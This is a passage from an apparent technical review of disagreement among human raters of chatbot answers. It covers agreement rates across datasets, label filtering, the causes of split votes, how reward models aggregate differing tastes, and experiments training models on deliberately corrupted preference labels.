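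In *GDPval*, OpenAI's Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations compare finished work from their own occupation, such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed 71% of the time, nearly the same as the rates given in earlier sections for experts judging research reports (71.4%) and travel plans (71.7%).

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) measured agreement on scores instead of choices. Three people scored the same ten AI answers to questions about business cases, and 46.7% of their pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. Three raters and ten answers give only 30 pairs, so the figure is imprecise.

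| Data | Year | Who rated | What they judged | Raters per item | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | 2019 | Researchers | Four short texts | At least 2 | Percent agreement, four options | 60% |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 2020 | Trained raters | Two summaries | Usually 1, with some shared items | Percent agreement | 72% |
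| InstructGPT | 2022 | Screened contractors; unscreened contractors | Chatbot answers, ranked | At least 2 | Percent agreement | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| Anthropic helpful-harmless | 2022 | Researchers against crowdworkers | Two chatbot answers | At least 2 | Percent agreement | About 63% |
| MT-Bench | 2023 | Mostly graduate students | Two chatbot answers | Varied | Percent agreement, with ties; without | 63%; 81% |
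| AlpacaFarm | 2023 | Selected crowdworkers | Two chatbot answers | 4 | One rater against the majority of three | 66% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | Specialist and general raters | Two chatbot answers | 3–5, of which 3 kept | Weighted kappa after filtering | 0.89 |
| TaP | 2025 | PhD students | Two chatbot answers | 3 | Percent agreement, with ties | 77–80% |
| Artificial Hivemind | 2025 | Human raters | Two answers to an open-ended request | 25 | Entropy of the votes | High on average |
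| HumanAgencyBench | 2025 | Online workers | One chatbot answer | About 5 | Alpha, one rater against the mean of the others | 0.32 |
| DesignPref | 2025 | Designers, possibly including students | Two phone screens | 20 | Percent agreement; alpha | 62.4%; 0.25 |
| GDPval | 2025 | Experts in the occupation | Finished professional work | 3 | Percent agreement | 71% |
| Business disciplines | 2026 | Trained annotators | One answer about a business case | 3 | Scores within ten points | 46.7% |

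### Ties and close pairs

In the MT-Bench votes, agreement between people depended on whether ties were included. On the first question of each conversation, two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time across 721 votes when "tie" counted as a verdict. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 81% across the remaining 479 votes. On the follow-up question, doing so raised agreement from 67% to 82%.

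These numbers imply about 270 disagreements on the first question. In only about 90 of them did the two people prefer opposite answers. In the rest, one person picked a winner and the other called a tie. Part of the increase to 81% is due to chance, because two people guessing at random would agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. Corrected for chance, agreement still rises from about 0.45 to 0.62.

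Some studies remove the tie option. Peng and colleagues made their raters choose a screen even when they saw little difference, which keeps the hard cases in the data and probably lowers agreement. A 62% agreement rate from forced choices and an 81% rate that excludes ties could therefore come from raters who are about equally consistent.

The choice of pairs matters about as much. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same model, and about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person. Agreement on the phone screens varied by a similar amount. It was 72% on forms but only 54% to 57% on camera, media-player, login and terms-of-service screens. The phone-screen researchers had suggested login screens as an example of a type with little room for variation.

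Agreement may also fall as models improve, because good answers tend to be harder to tell apart. Anthropic's reward model correctly predicted 74% of crowdworkers' choices between answers from the company's earliest chatbots and 67% between answers from its latest. The Anthropic paper attributes the drop to this difficulty, although the figures measure the reward model's accuracy rather than agreement among people.

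### Filtering out disagreement

HelpSteer3's agreement score of 0.89 is more than three times the 0.268 that Zhang and colleagues report on the same kind of measure for MultiPref, another set of human comparisons. Most of that difference could come from filtering. HelpSteer3 uses a filtering procedure from an earlier dataset, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) gives that dataset's figures at each stage.

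Three to five people rated each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The weighted kappa of these raw ratings was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

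Suppose five people rate a pair of answers −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The rule keeps only 1, 2 and 2, which all favor the second answer, although two of the five raters preferred the first.

The rule can never drop a pair that has five ratings. The scale has no zero, so at least three of the five must favour the same answer, and three ratings that favour the same answer are never more than 2 points apart. If five people chose among the six options at random, the squared gap between two ratings the rule keeps for the same pair would average about 1, compared with about 9 for ratings of different pairs. Weighted kappa would therefore be about 0.9, or about 0.8 if −1 and 1 count as one step apart.

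The real raters agreed far more than chance would predict, with a raw kappa of 0.489. But a filtered kappa near 0.9 is very weak evidence of how often the original raters agreed. The HelpSteer3 paper credits strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering. The first two may have helped, but the final figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

Other datasets remove disagreement in different ways. *HelpSteer2* (2024) excluded raters who often disagreed with others, along with outlying ratings, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) discarded 15% of its items because three raters had given conflicting preferences. A test built this way contains few contested cases, so a model's score on it may be a poor measure of how the model handles them.

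Filtering out ratings can be reasonable if they are mostly mistakes, but it does not always produce a better model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out raters with poor agreement did not improve the reward model, and that attempts at filtering generally made it less accurate.

### Expertise, training and narrower questions

Expertise affects these rates less than one might expect. The best comparison comes from the summarization study, because its researchers and hired raters judged summaries from the same model. The researchers, who had designed the task and trained the raters, agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points), and the hired raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points).

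GDPval's experts knew the occupation and spent more than an hour on each judgment, yet they agreed about as often as OpenAI's contractors did on chatbot answers. This comparison is looser because the two groups judged different work. Perhaps the experts' task was harder and less experienced people would have agreed less often on it, but there is no way to tell without non-experts rating the same work.

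Screening raters does not reliably increase agreement either. In the InstructGPT paper, the unscreened contractors agreed with each other nearly five percentage points more often than the screened ones. OpenAI screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful answers, and people with these skills may have more to disagree about. The two groups may also have judged pairs of different difficulty.

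Training seems to make raters agree more with the people who train them. The two summarization studies suggest this when their agreement rates are put on the same scale by correcting for chance. In 2019, hired raters worked from instructions and about 100 examples. Their agreement with the researchers was 0.28, well below the researchers' agreement with each other (0.47). In 2020, the researchers gave raters immediate feedback on practice items, kept only raters who met a minimum level of agreement, and discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat room. The raters' agreement with the researchers rose to 0.54, while the researchers' agreement with each other was almost unchanged at 0.46.

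The tasks differed in other ways, so training may not explain the whole improvement. But training apparently closed the gap between raters and researchers without making the researchers agree more with one another. Their agreement rose only when they discussed the comparisons, to about 95%. Some may have noticed errors and others may have given way, and judgments made after discussion are not independent.

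Asking narrower questions has a clearer effect on agreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared asking crowdworkers for one overall preference between two answers with asking them to judge helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 61.7% of the time on the overall preference, 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. To choose an overall winner, raters must also decide how much safety matters relative to helpfulness, and separate questions remove that source of disagreement.

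A gain of five to seven points could substantially reduce the number of comparisons needed. If the disagreement were random error, the formula in the previous section implies that learning from the overall preference would take 4.3 times as many comparisons as learning from error-free ones, compared with 2.6 times for helpfulness and 3.0 times for safety. The practical benefit is smaller because each pair needs two judgments, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

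Raters also agree more on some narrow questions than on others. In the graphic-design ratings of Zhu and colleagues, the shared signal was about twice as strong for typography and spatial accuracy as for colour harmony. People can check whether a poster has the requested text in the requested place, but whether its colours go together is largely a matter of taste.

### What an agreement rate does not explain

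These agreement rates, from the designers' 62.4% to GDPval's 71%, don't separate random error from differences of taste. Agreement rose when questions were narrower, but the cause is unclear, because a simpler question could reduce both careless errors and differences in priorities.

Peng and colleagues came close to measuring how often raters agree with themselves. Thirteen of their raters returned to the 106 pairs of screens on which the group had split 10–10 or 11–9. Each rater saw their earlier choice, wrote a reason for it and could change it. They kept 92.7% of their choices. If the original choices had been coin tosses, fresh judgments would have matched only about half of them, but these raters could see their previous answers and had to justify them, which may have made them reluctant to change.

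## Why raters disagree, and what one learned score does when tastes differ

### What split votes are about

To find out why raters disagree, Zhang and colleagues read chatbot answers that had split them. The answers came from two datasets that include every rater's judgment. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, and could call a tie or say that one answer was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred each person's preference from the difference between their two scores.

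A pair of answers counted as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this measure, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, often giving a pair more than one cause. The table shows how often each cause applied.

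| Cause | What raters disagreed about, with examples | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Whether a request to pretend to be a database server calls for a description or a simulation | 20% | 22% |
| Length | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Whether to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which of two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" is better | 14% | 22% |
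| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to respond to a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
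| Errors | Whether an answer contains a mistake, and how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters, and that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence more than 75% of them. Length was the most common cause in both datasets.

The evidence for this is indirect, because the researchers inferred the causes from the answers rather than asking the raters. Two answers to the same request usually differ in length or format, so a reader can find a plausible difference of taste even where one rater misclicked. The table also covers only pairs the raters disagreed on. If a similar share of the pairs they agreed on also differed noticeably in length, length would explain little of the disagreement. The three researchers themselves agreed only moderately about the causes, with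 a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

### Ratings without a settled preference

A rater who has no view about an answer still has to give it a score. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings therefore express no stable preference, and that researchers should check for this before deciding how to combine ratings. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Some people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and others form a view on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

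The researchers looked for similar behaviour in two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful requests were. They used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. This was true of 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

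They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent 56% of the time. Both PRISM figures can be right only if the less consistent half of the raters supplied at most about 35% of the cases. Many of those raters' individual rates may therefore be based on only a few cases.

The test is weaker because raters in PluriHarms scored similar prompts, never the same prompt twice. All 673 cases came from seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so a gap between a rater's two scores could be correct. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

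PRISM offers more direct evidence, because some people scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 such contradictions and judged that the person had no real preference in 57% of them and formed one on the spot in 32%. But they chose only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 cases don't show how often people contradict themselves.

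For 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms, removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistent ratings bias the results towards leniency.

Another possible explanation is that someone who scores nearly every request close to 100 has little room to show a gap, so a test based on gaps will tend to classify strict raters as consistent. Filtering may then remove lenient people along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

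### Using self-agreement to separate error from taste

Asking people the same question twice is a better way to separate error from taste. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) show in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* how to use the results to adjust a set of votes. They define a person's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if asked many times without remembering earlier answers.

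Let p be the chance that someone departs from their primary label on a yes-or-no question. Two answers from the same person differ if exactly one of them is a departure. The rate of self-disagreement is therefore r = 2p(1 − p), which gives

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

If a share v of all votes are "yes", the share of people whose primary label is "yes" is

(v − p) / (1 − 2p).

In the earlier example, the vote split 84–16. If people always repeat their own answers, p is 0 and the split stays at 84–16. If they repeat them 85% of the time, p is about 0.08 and the adjusted split is 91–9. If they repeat them 73% of the time, p is 0.16 and the adjusted split is 100–0, so all the disagreement was error.

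Gordon and colleagues applied the method to 1.8 million online comments that people had judged toxic or not toxic. They used about 100,000 repeated judgments in the data to estimate that people departed from their primary label 12% of the time. For ratings of adult content on web pages, the figure was 5%.

An ideal system that always gives the most popular answer would match 79.1% of the original ratings on adult content and 79.5% of the primary labels, so nearly all of the disagreement was stable. When it flagged a comment as toxic, it would match 71% of the original ratings and 77% of the primary labels. Removing error reduced the disagreement about toxicity, but most of it remained.

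Testing a model against majority votes hides how much less well it matches individual raters. One toxicity model had an AUROC of 0.97 against majority labels but 0.73 against individual people's primary labels. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The method is limited by its assumption that people are equally likely to depart from their primary label in either direction. It also can't distinguish differences in taste from differences in how people understand the question. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both could be self-consistent, and clearer instructions might remove the disagreement.

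The share of disagreement that comes from error rather than taste therefore seems to vary by task. For chatbot answers, that share is largely unknown because most of the widely used preference datasets lack the repeated judgments needed to measure it.

### A mild majority and a strong minority

A standard reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking. When people's tastes differ, that score depends on both what they like and how consistently they vote.

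Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 0.5 score units and 40% prefer answer B by 3. Averaged over all raters, B is better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 units. If every rater always chooses the answer they prefer, A still wins 60% of the votes.

Now suppose that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model. A's supporters have only a slight preference, so they choose A 62% of the time. B's supporters choose A only 5% of the time. A's share of the vote is

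0.6 × 0.622 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 0.392,

or about 39%. A reward model trained on the first set of votes will score A higher, and one trained on the second set will score B higher, although the raters' tastes are the same in both cases.

The next table shows the cases between these extremes. Its values come from multiplying each preference by a consistency factor and then applying the Bradley-Terry formula, so a higher factor means less noise.

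| Consistency factor | A's supporters who choose A | B's supporters who choose B | A's share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 57% | 48% |
| 1 | 62% | 95% | 39% |
| 3 | 82% | Nearly 100% | 49% |
| 4 | 88% | Nearly 100% | 53% |
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 60% |

B wins if the factor is below about 3.2. Noise helps here because people with weak preferences change their votes more often than people with strong ones, so the votes show how much each group cares. Without noise, a vote shows only which answer someone prefers.

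Only noise that depends on the strength of a preference has this effect. If everyone misclicks 10% of the time regardless of how much they care, A still gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the votes.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with two equally common types of people and three answers. The first type scores the answers 6, 1 and 4, and the second scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, at 5, compared with 4.5 for the first. But standard training ranks the first answer higher when raters have the usual amount of Bradley-Terry noise. If raters are half as consistent, it ranks the second answer higher.

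### One score per answer amounts to a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that when preferences differ because of hidden context, a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives.

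When training has fit the scores as well as possible, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it actually had. An answer's predicted wins rise with its score, so if every pair of answers appears equally often, the answer with more actual wins must get the higher score.

Borda is also a voting rule, and the reward model has the same problems. Suppose 60% of raters consistently rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while the other 40% consistently rank them B, C, A.

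| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others head-to-head, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. If the developer had left out C, A would have won. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of how AI training combines people's preferences, describes the same failure and notes that every training objective of this kind amounts to a rule for collective decisions.

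Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely said they preferred C to B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to do this.

The ranking also depends on which answers the developer compares most often. Shirali and colleagues estimated how strongly different political groups preferred the options in 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change which option came first. This problem arises even with unlimited votes.

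Borda counts can also favour answers that few people particularly like. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people strongly prefer long summaries, another third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium-length ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average scores, but medium-length summaries get the highest Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training ranks answers by their average score if individual scores vary around each answer's average independently and in the same way for every answer. This assumption is reasonable for random error but poor for differences in taste when some answers are divisive and others are not.

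### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

A better training method cannot fully solve the problem if the data consists of anonymous votes. Suppose the votes on two answers split 50–50. Everyone might be indifferent, or 79% of raters might prefer A by 0.5 units while 21% prefer B by 3, which produces almost exactly the same split under the Bradley-Terry model. In the second case, B is better on average by about 0.24 units, but nothing in the votes distinguishes the two cases.

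Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters vote without noise, even unlimited comparisons do not always reveal which answers have the highest average score. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to noisy raters, including those who follow the Bradley-Terry model. Noise therefore provides some information about how strongly people prefer an answer, but not always enough to determine the average.

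Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much satisfaction people can lose because this information is missing. Their measure, distortion, is the average satisfaction people would get from the best possible choice, divided by the average satisfaction they actually get. A distortion of 2 means people get half the satisfaction they could. They assume that each person assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model.

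If raters who value one answer at 1 and another at 0 would choose the one they value more 73% of the time, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below about 1.08. If they would choose it 99.3% of the time, the limit rises to about 2.5. The worst-case distortion therefore increases as raters become more consistent, no matter how many of them vote.

These are worst cases, and typical losses could be much smaller. Gölz and colleagues construct them by imagining a small minority who value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else places a tiny value on every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, every comparison splits 50–50, so no method can identify the special answer, even though its average value is much higher than the others'.

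As raters become very consistent, the worst-case distortion from standard training is at least about twice the lowest achievable. If the developer also requires the trained chatbot to stay close to its original behaviour, as developers commonly do, this distortion can grow exponentially with the raters' consistency.

An alternative called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Instead of scoring each answer, it looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat in more than half of comparisons. However, it is not always sensitive to strong preferences. If the raters in the 60–40 example vote without noise, it also chooses A.

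Some methods try to reduce the bias without identifying raters. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) replaces the usual training penalty and tests the result on 200 simulated people and 43,834 pairs of answers. The angle between the learned preferences and the true average preferences, where 0° is a perfect match, fell from 63° with standard training to 41° with the new penalty. This is consistent with the impossibility results, which show that no method works for every population. A method can still do better for the populations found in practice, although this test used an AI model to simulate people.

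### Giving each answer a range of scores

Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't detect which answers divide raters. They trained reward models on two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and tested them on 500 new pairs of answers from each. The models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters had split as when they had agreed. This was true even when the researchers trained them on every individual vote instead of the majority choice.

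They also tested whether a small gap between two scores could identify pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. Models trained on majority labels had an AUROC of 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Two larger published reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. Single scores don't represent disagreement well because a small gap can mean either that raters disagree or that they find the answers equally good.

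Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict an average score and a variance for each answer. They used every rater's vote, including ties, and distinguished slight from significant preferences. AUROC for detecting disagreement rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. The new model predicted individual raters' choices as well as the standard one did, with 66.4% accuracy against 66.3% on MultiPref. Another version, which predicted how many raters would give each score from 1 to 5, reached an AUROC of 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate at predicting choices. These models detect disagreement better than chance but still miss much of it.

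Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed an earlier method of this kind and showed how a developer might use the variance. They worked with Anthropic's data, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A standard reward model has no information about which of the two a rater was judging. The researchers tested it on jailbreaks, requests worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

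A reward model trained only on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer higher on 52% of jailbreaks. One trained only on harmlessness data did so on 4%, but it was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful answer. A model trained on both kinds of data scored the harmful answer higher on 25%. When the researchers instead predicted a range of scores for each answer and compared answers by the bottom 1% of their ranges, this fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

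When a model predicts both an average score and a standard deviation for each answer, comparisons alone can't determine the scale, because doubling all of these numbers leaves the predicted votes the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) fixes the scale by adding two labels to each answer, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar.

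For example, suppose the low bar is at 0, the high bar is at 1, and scores follow a bell curve. If an answer clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time, its average score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the first figure is 69% instead, the average is still 1, but the standard deviation is 2.

The researchers trained several small reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a standard benchmark of preference pairs. Trained on MultiPref, a standard model reached 71.7% accuracy and one with an unanchored variance reached 73.2%. The versions with two extra labels reached 78.4% to 82.1%. In a separate test with an even smaller model, accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers used half of the extra labels.

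The cause of these gains is uncertain. The extra labels came from another reward model or from an AI judge, so the new models had information from stronger systems that the standard models lacked. That information may have improved accuracy whether or not the variance was right. The gains were also smaller on a second benchmark, PPE-P, where one of the new models trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, below the standard model's 59.3%.

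The main drawback of these methods is that developers must collect and keep more detailed ratings. Zhang and colleagues' method requires several votes on each pair in the training data, although the trained model can then flag likely disagreements on new pairs. Fang and colleagues' method requires two more labels per answer, and in their analysis, a shortage of those labels limits accuracy even if comparisons are plentiful. A developer who knows that an answer is divisive also still doesn't know which people would like it.

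### Scores for groups and individuals

A difference of taste limits how many people one answer can satisfy, but a model that knew each person's taste could satisfy them all.

Even if a developer wants one answer for everyone, information about the raters helps. The simplest addition is a record of which judgments came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgments by the same rater to estimate how much preferences vary, then partly correct the training for that variation. This requires at least two judgments from each person, but no information about who they are.

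If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, a developer who has a vote from every type of rater on every pair can recover the average preference exactly. For example, if one type prefers A by 0.5 and an equally common type prefers B by 3, both choose A with probability 0.622 × 0.0474 = 0.0295, and both choose B with probability 0.378 × 0.953 = 0.360. The logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is −2.5, the sum of the two preferences (0.5 − 3). Dividing by two gives the average.

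However, this calculation uses only unanimous votes, so it would discard about 61% of the data in the example. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any method that trains a chatbot directly on such votes and reliably finds the best average must discard every split vote. With ten types that each split evenly, only about one pair in 500 would be unanimous. The alternative, training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

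The researchers tested the unanimous-vote method with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model's agreement with the true average preference rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To get enough unanimous votes, they sampled the simulated preferences repeatedly until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

A chatbot can also give different groups different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that needs only one comparison per person and a record of that person's groups, which can overlap. For each group, the method matches the best worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues found for a whole population.

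The amount of data needed depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. A group that makes up 1% of users needs about as many comparisons from its own members as a group that makes up half of them, so reaching the same accuracy for the smaller group takes about 50 times as many users overall. Adding more groups requires comparatively little extra data, as long as none of them is very small.

The researchers tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person and chose a mix of coffees to serve to members of six overlapping groups, defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. They then compared each group's satisfaction to the level that the best fixed mix for that group would have provided.

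For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix would have given 8% more satisfaction than the new method, 12% more than serving all four coffees equally often, and 28% more than Nash learning, which served everyone the same mix. Training on the whole population raised average satisfaction but left some groups worse off than no training at all. The researchers used a separate sample to look for groups with unusual tastes, so the new method's benefit would probably be smaller for groups chosen at random.

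A score for each group helps only to the extent that the group's members share tastes. A score for each person would also capture differences within groups, but each person would have to supply enough judgments to train it, and a developer could no longer reduce random error by averaging over many people. This approach also depends on people having stable preferences, which Ghafouri and colleagues question.

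### Asking the user

A chatbot can sometimes resolve a disagreement by asking what the user wants. For example, it could ask someone choosing a necklace whether they would like a list of factors to consider or a quick opinion. This might help most with unclear requests, which accounted for about a fifth of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied. Asking requires no extra ratings, but it takes the user's time.

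Common tests also discourage chatbots from asking for clarification. Zhang and colleagues had an AI model score answers to unclear requests out of 10. Answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while those that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real conversations. In six cases, a chatbot had asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and the AI judge marked that chatbot as the loser in five. A developer who selects models by such scores will tend to get one that guesses what the user means.

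### What no rule can settle

Better data could show that 60% of people slightly prefer answer A and 40% strongly prefer answer B, but a developer who must give everyone the same answer would still have to choose a rule for combining those preferences. A majority vote favours A, while averaging people's scores favours B. Shirali and colleagues prefer the average, partly because comparisons reveal only the differences between one person's scores. Adding 10 to all of that person's scores would not change any votes, and weighted averages are the only rules whose rankings would also stay the same. But they describe the choice of rule as a social and policy question, and say that a policymaker might reasonably give more weight to disadvantaged people.

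Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would slightly prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. The information could determine whether the minority who need a grant can afford college. Averaged across all users, including it is better, but standard training may teach the chatbot to leave it out. But the researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could be dangerous if the people who hold them are extreme.

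Averaging also assumes that a unit of score means the same for everyone. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how consistently someone votes, and both Gölz and colleagues and Brodkey and colleagues assume that everyone's votes are equally noisy. In the 60–40 example, B's supporters appear to care six times as much as A's. They would produce exactly the same votes if they cared only as much as A's supporters but voted six times as consistently.

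## Training on wrong preference labels, and methods that correct for them

Researchers can measure the harm that wrong labels do by starting with labels they treat as correct, reversing some of them and training a model on the result. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled experiment of this kind in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used a language model with 11 billion parameters as the judge and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model, with 770 million parameters, wrote eight answers to each request, and the judge chose a winner in each of four pairs. The researchers reversed between 5% and 50% of these choices and trained the small model on them. They then used the judge to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before this training.

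The harm grew faster as errors became more common. When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional ten percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, since the trained model won more than half of its comparisons. It did worse than the untrained version only when the labels were completely random.

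This pattern fits the earlier result that random errors at rate ε shrink an answer's lead to 1 − 2ε times its error-free size. Raising the error rate from 10% to 20% removes a quarter of the remaining lead, while raising it from 40% to 50% removes all of it.

The result at 45% is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement caps learning. Two raters who each make independent errors 45% of the time agree on only 50.5% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Likewise, the steep part of the curve, where error rates exceed 40%, corresponds to agreement below 52%. In the studies described earlier, raters mostly agreed on 60% to 80% of pairs. Even if random error caused all of their disagreement and was equally likely on every pair, their error rates would be only about 28% at 60% agreement and 11% at 80%.

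In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025), Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 20,000 preference pairs from each of two datasets. Reversing 40% of the labels lowered its win rate against reference answers from 84.5% to 79.6% on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from an AI model.

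In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs with some of the labels reversed. Its win rate against the same model trained on the original labels was 45.9% with 10% of labels reversed, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

### How many real labels are wrong

Gao and colleagues say that 20% to 40% of the preference pairs used in training are "noisy", and they list rates from several datasets, including 19% to 37% for human raters on MT-Bench. These two figures match the disagreement rates implied by an earlier section, where raters agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. They therefore count every disagreement as an error, even when one rater picked a winner and the other called a tie.

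Even if every disagreement involved a mistake, only one of the two raters would have to be wrong. If errors are independent and equally likely on every pair, 19% disagreement then implies that each rater errs about 11% of the time. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless cites the higher range as evidence that many labels are corrupted or inconsistent.

Automatic estimates of labelling errors can also be unreliable. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for likely labelling mistakes. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer and 39.0% of those in Anthropic's data. If 39% of Anthropic's labels were random errors, no model could match more than 61% of them, but Anthropic's own reward model predicted 67% to 74% of its crowdworkers' choices. The paper reports about twice as many items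 as pairs, which suggests that Cleanlab assessed each answer separately. If so, it may have flagged a good answer as mislabelled because it lost to a better one.

### How a wrong label affects training

Most of these experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A language model gives every possible answer a probability, and DPO scores an answer by how much training has changed that probability:

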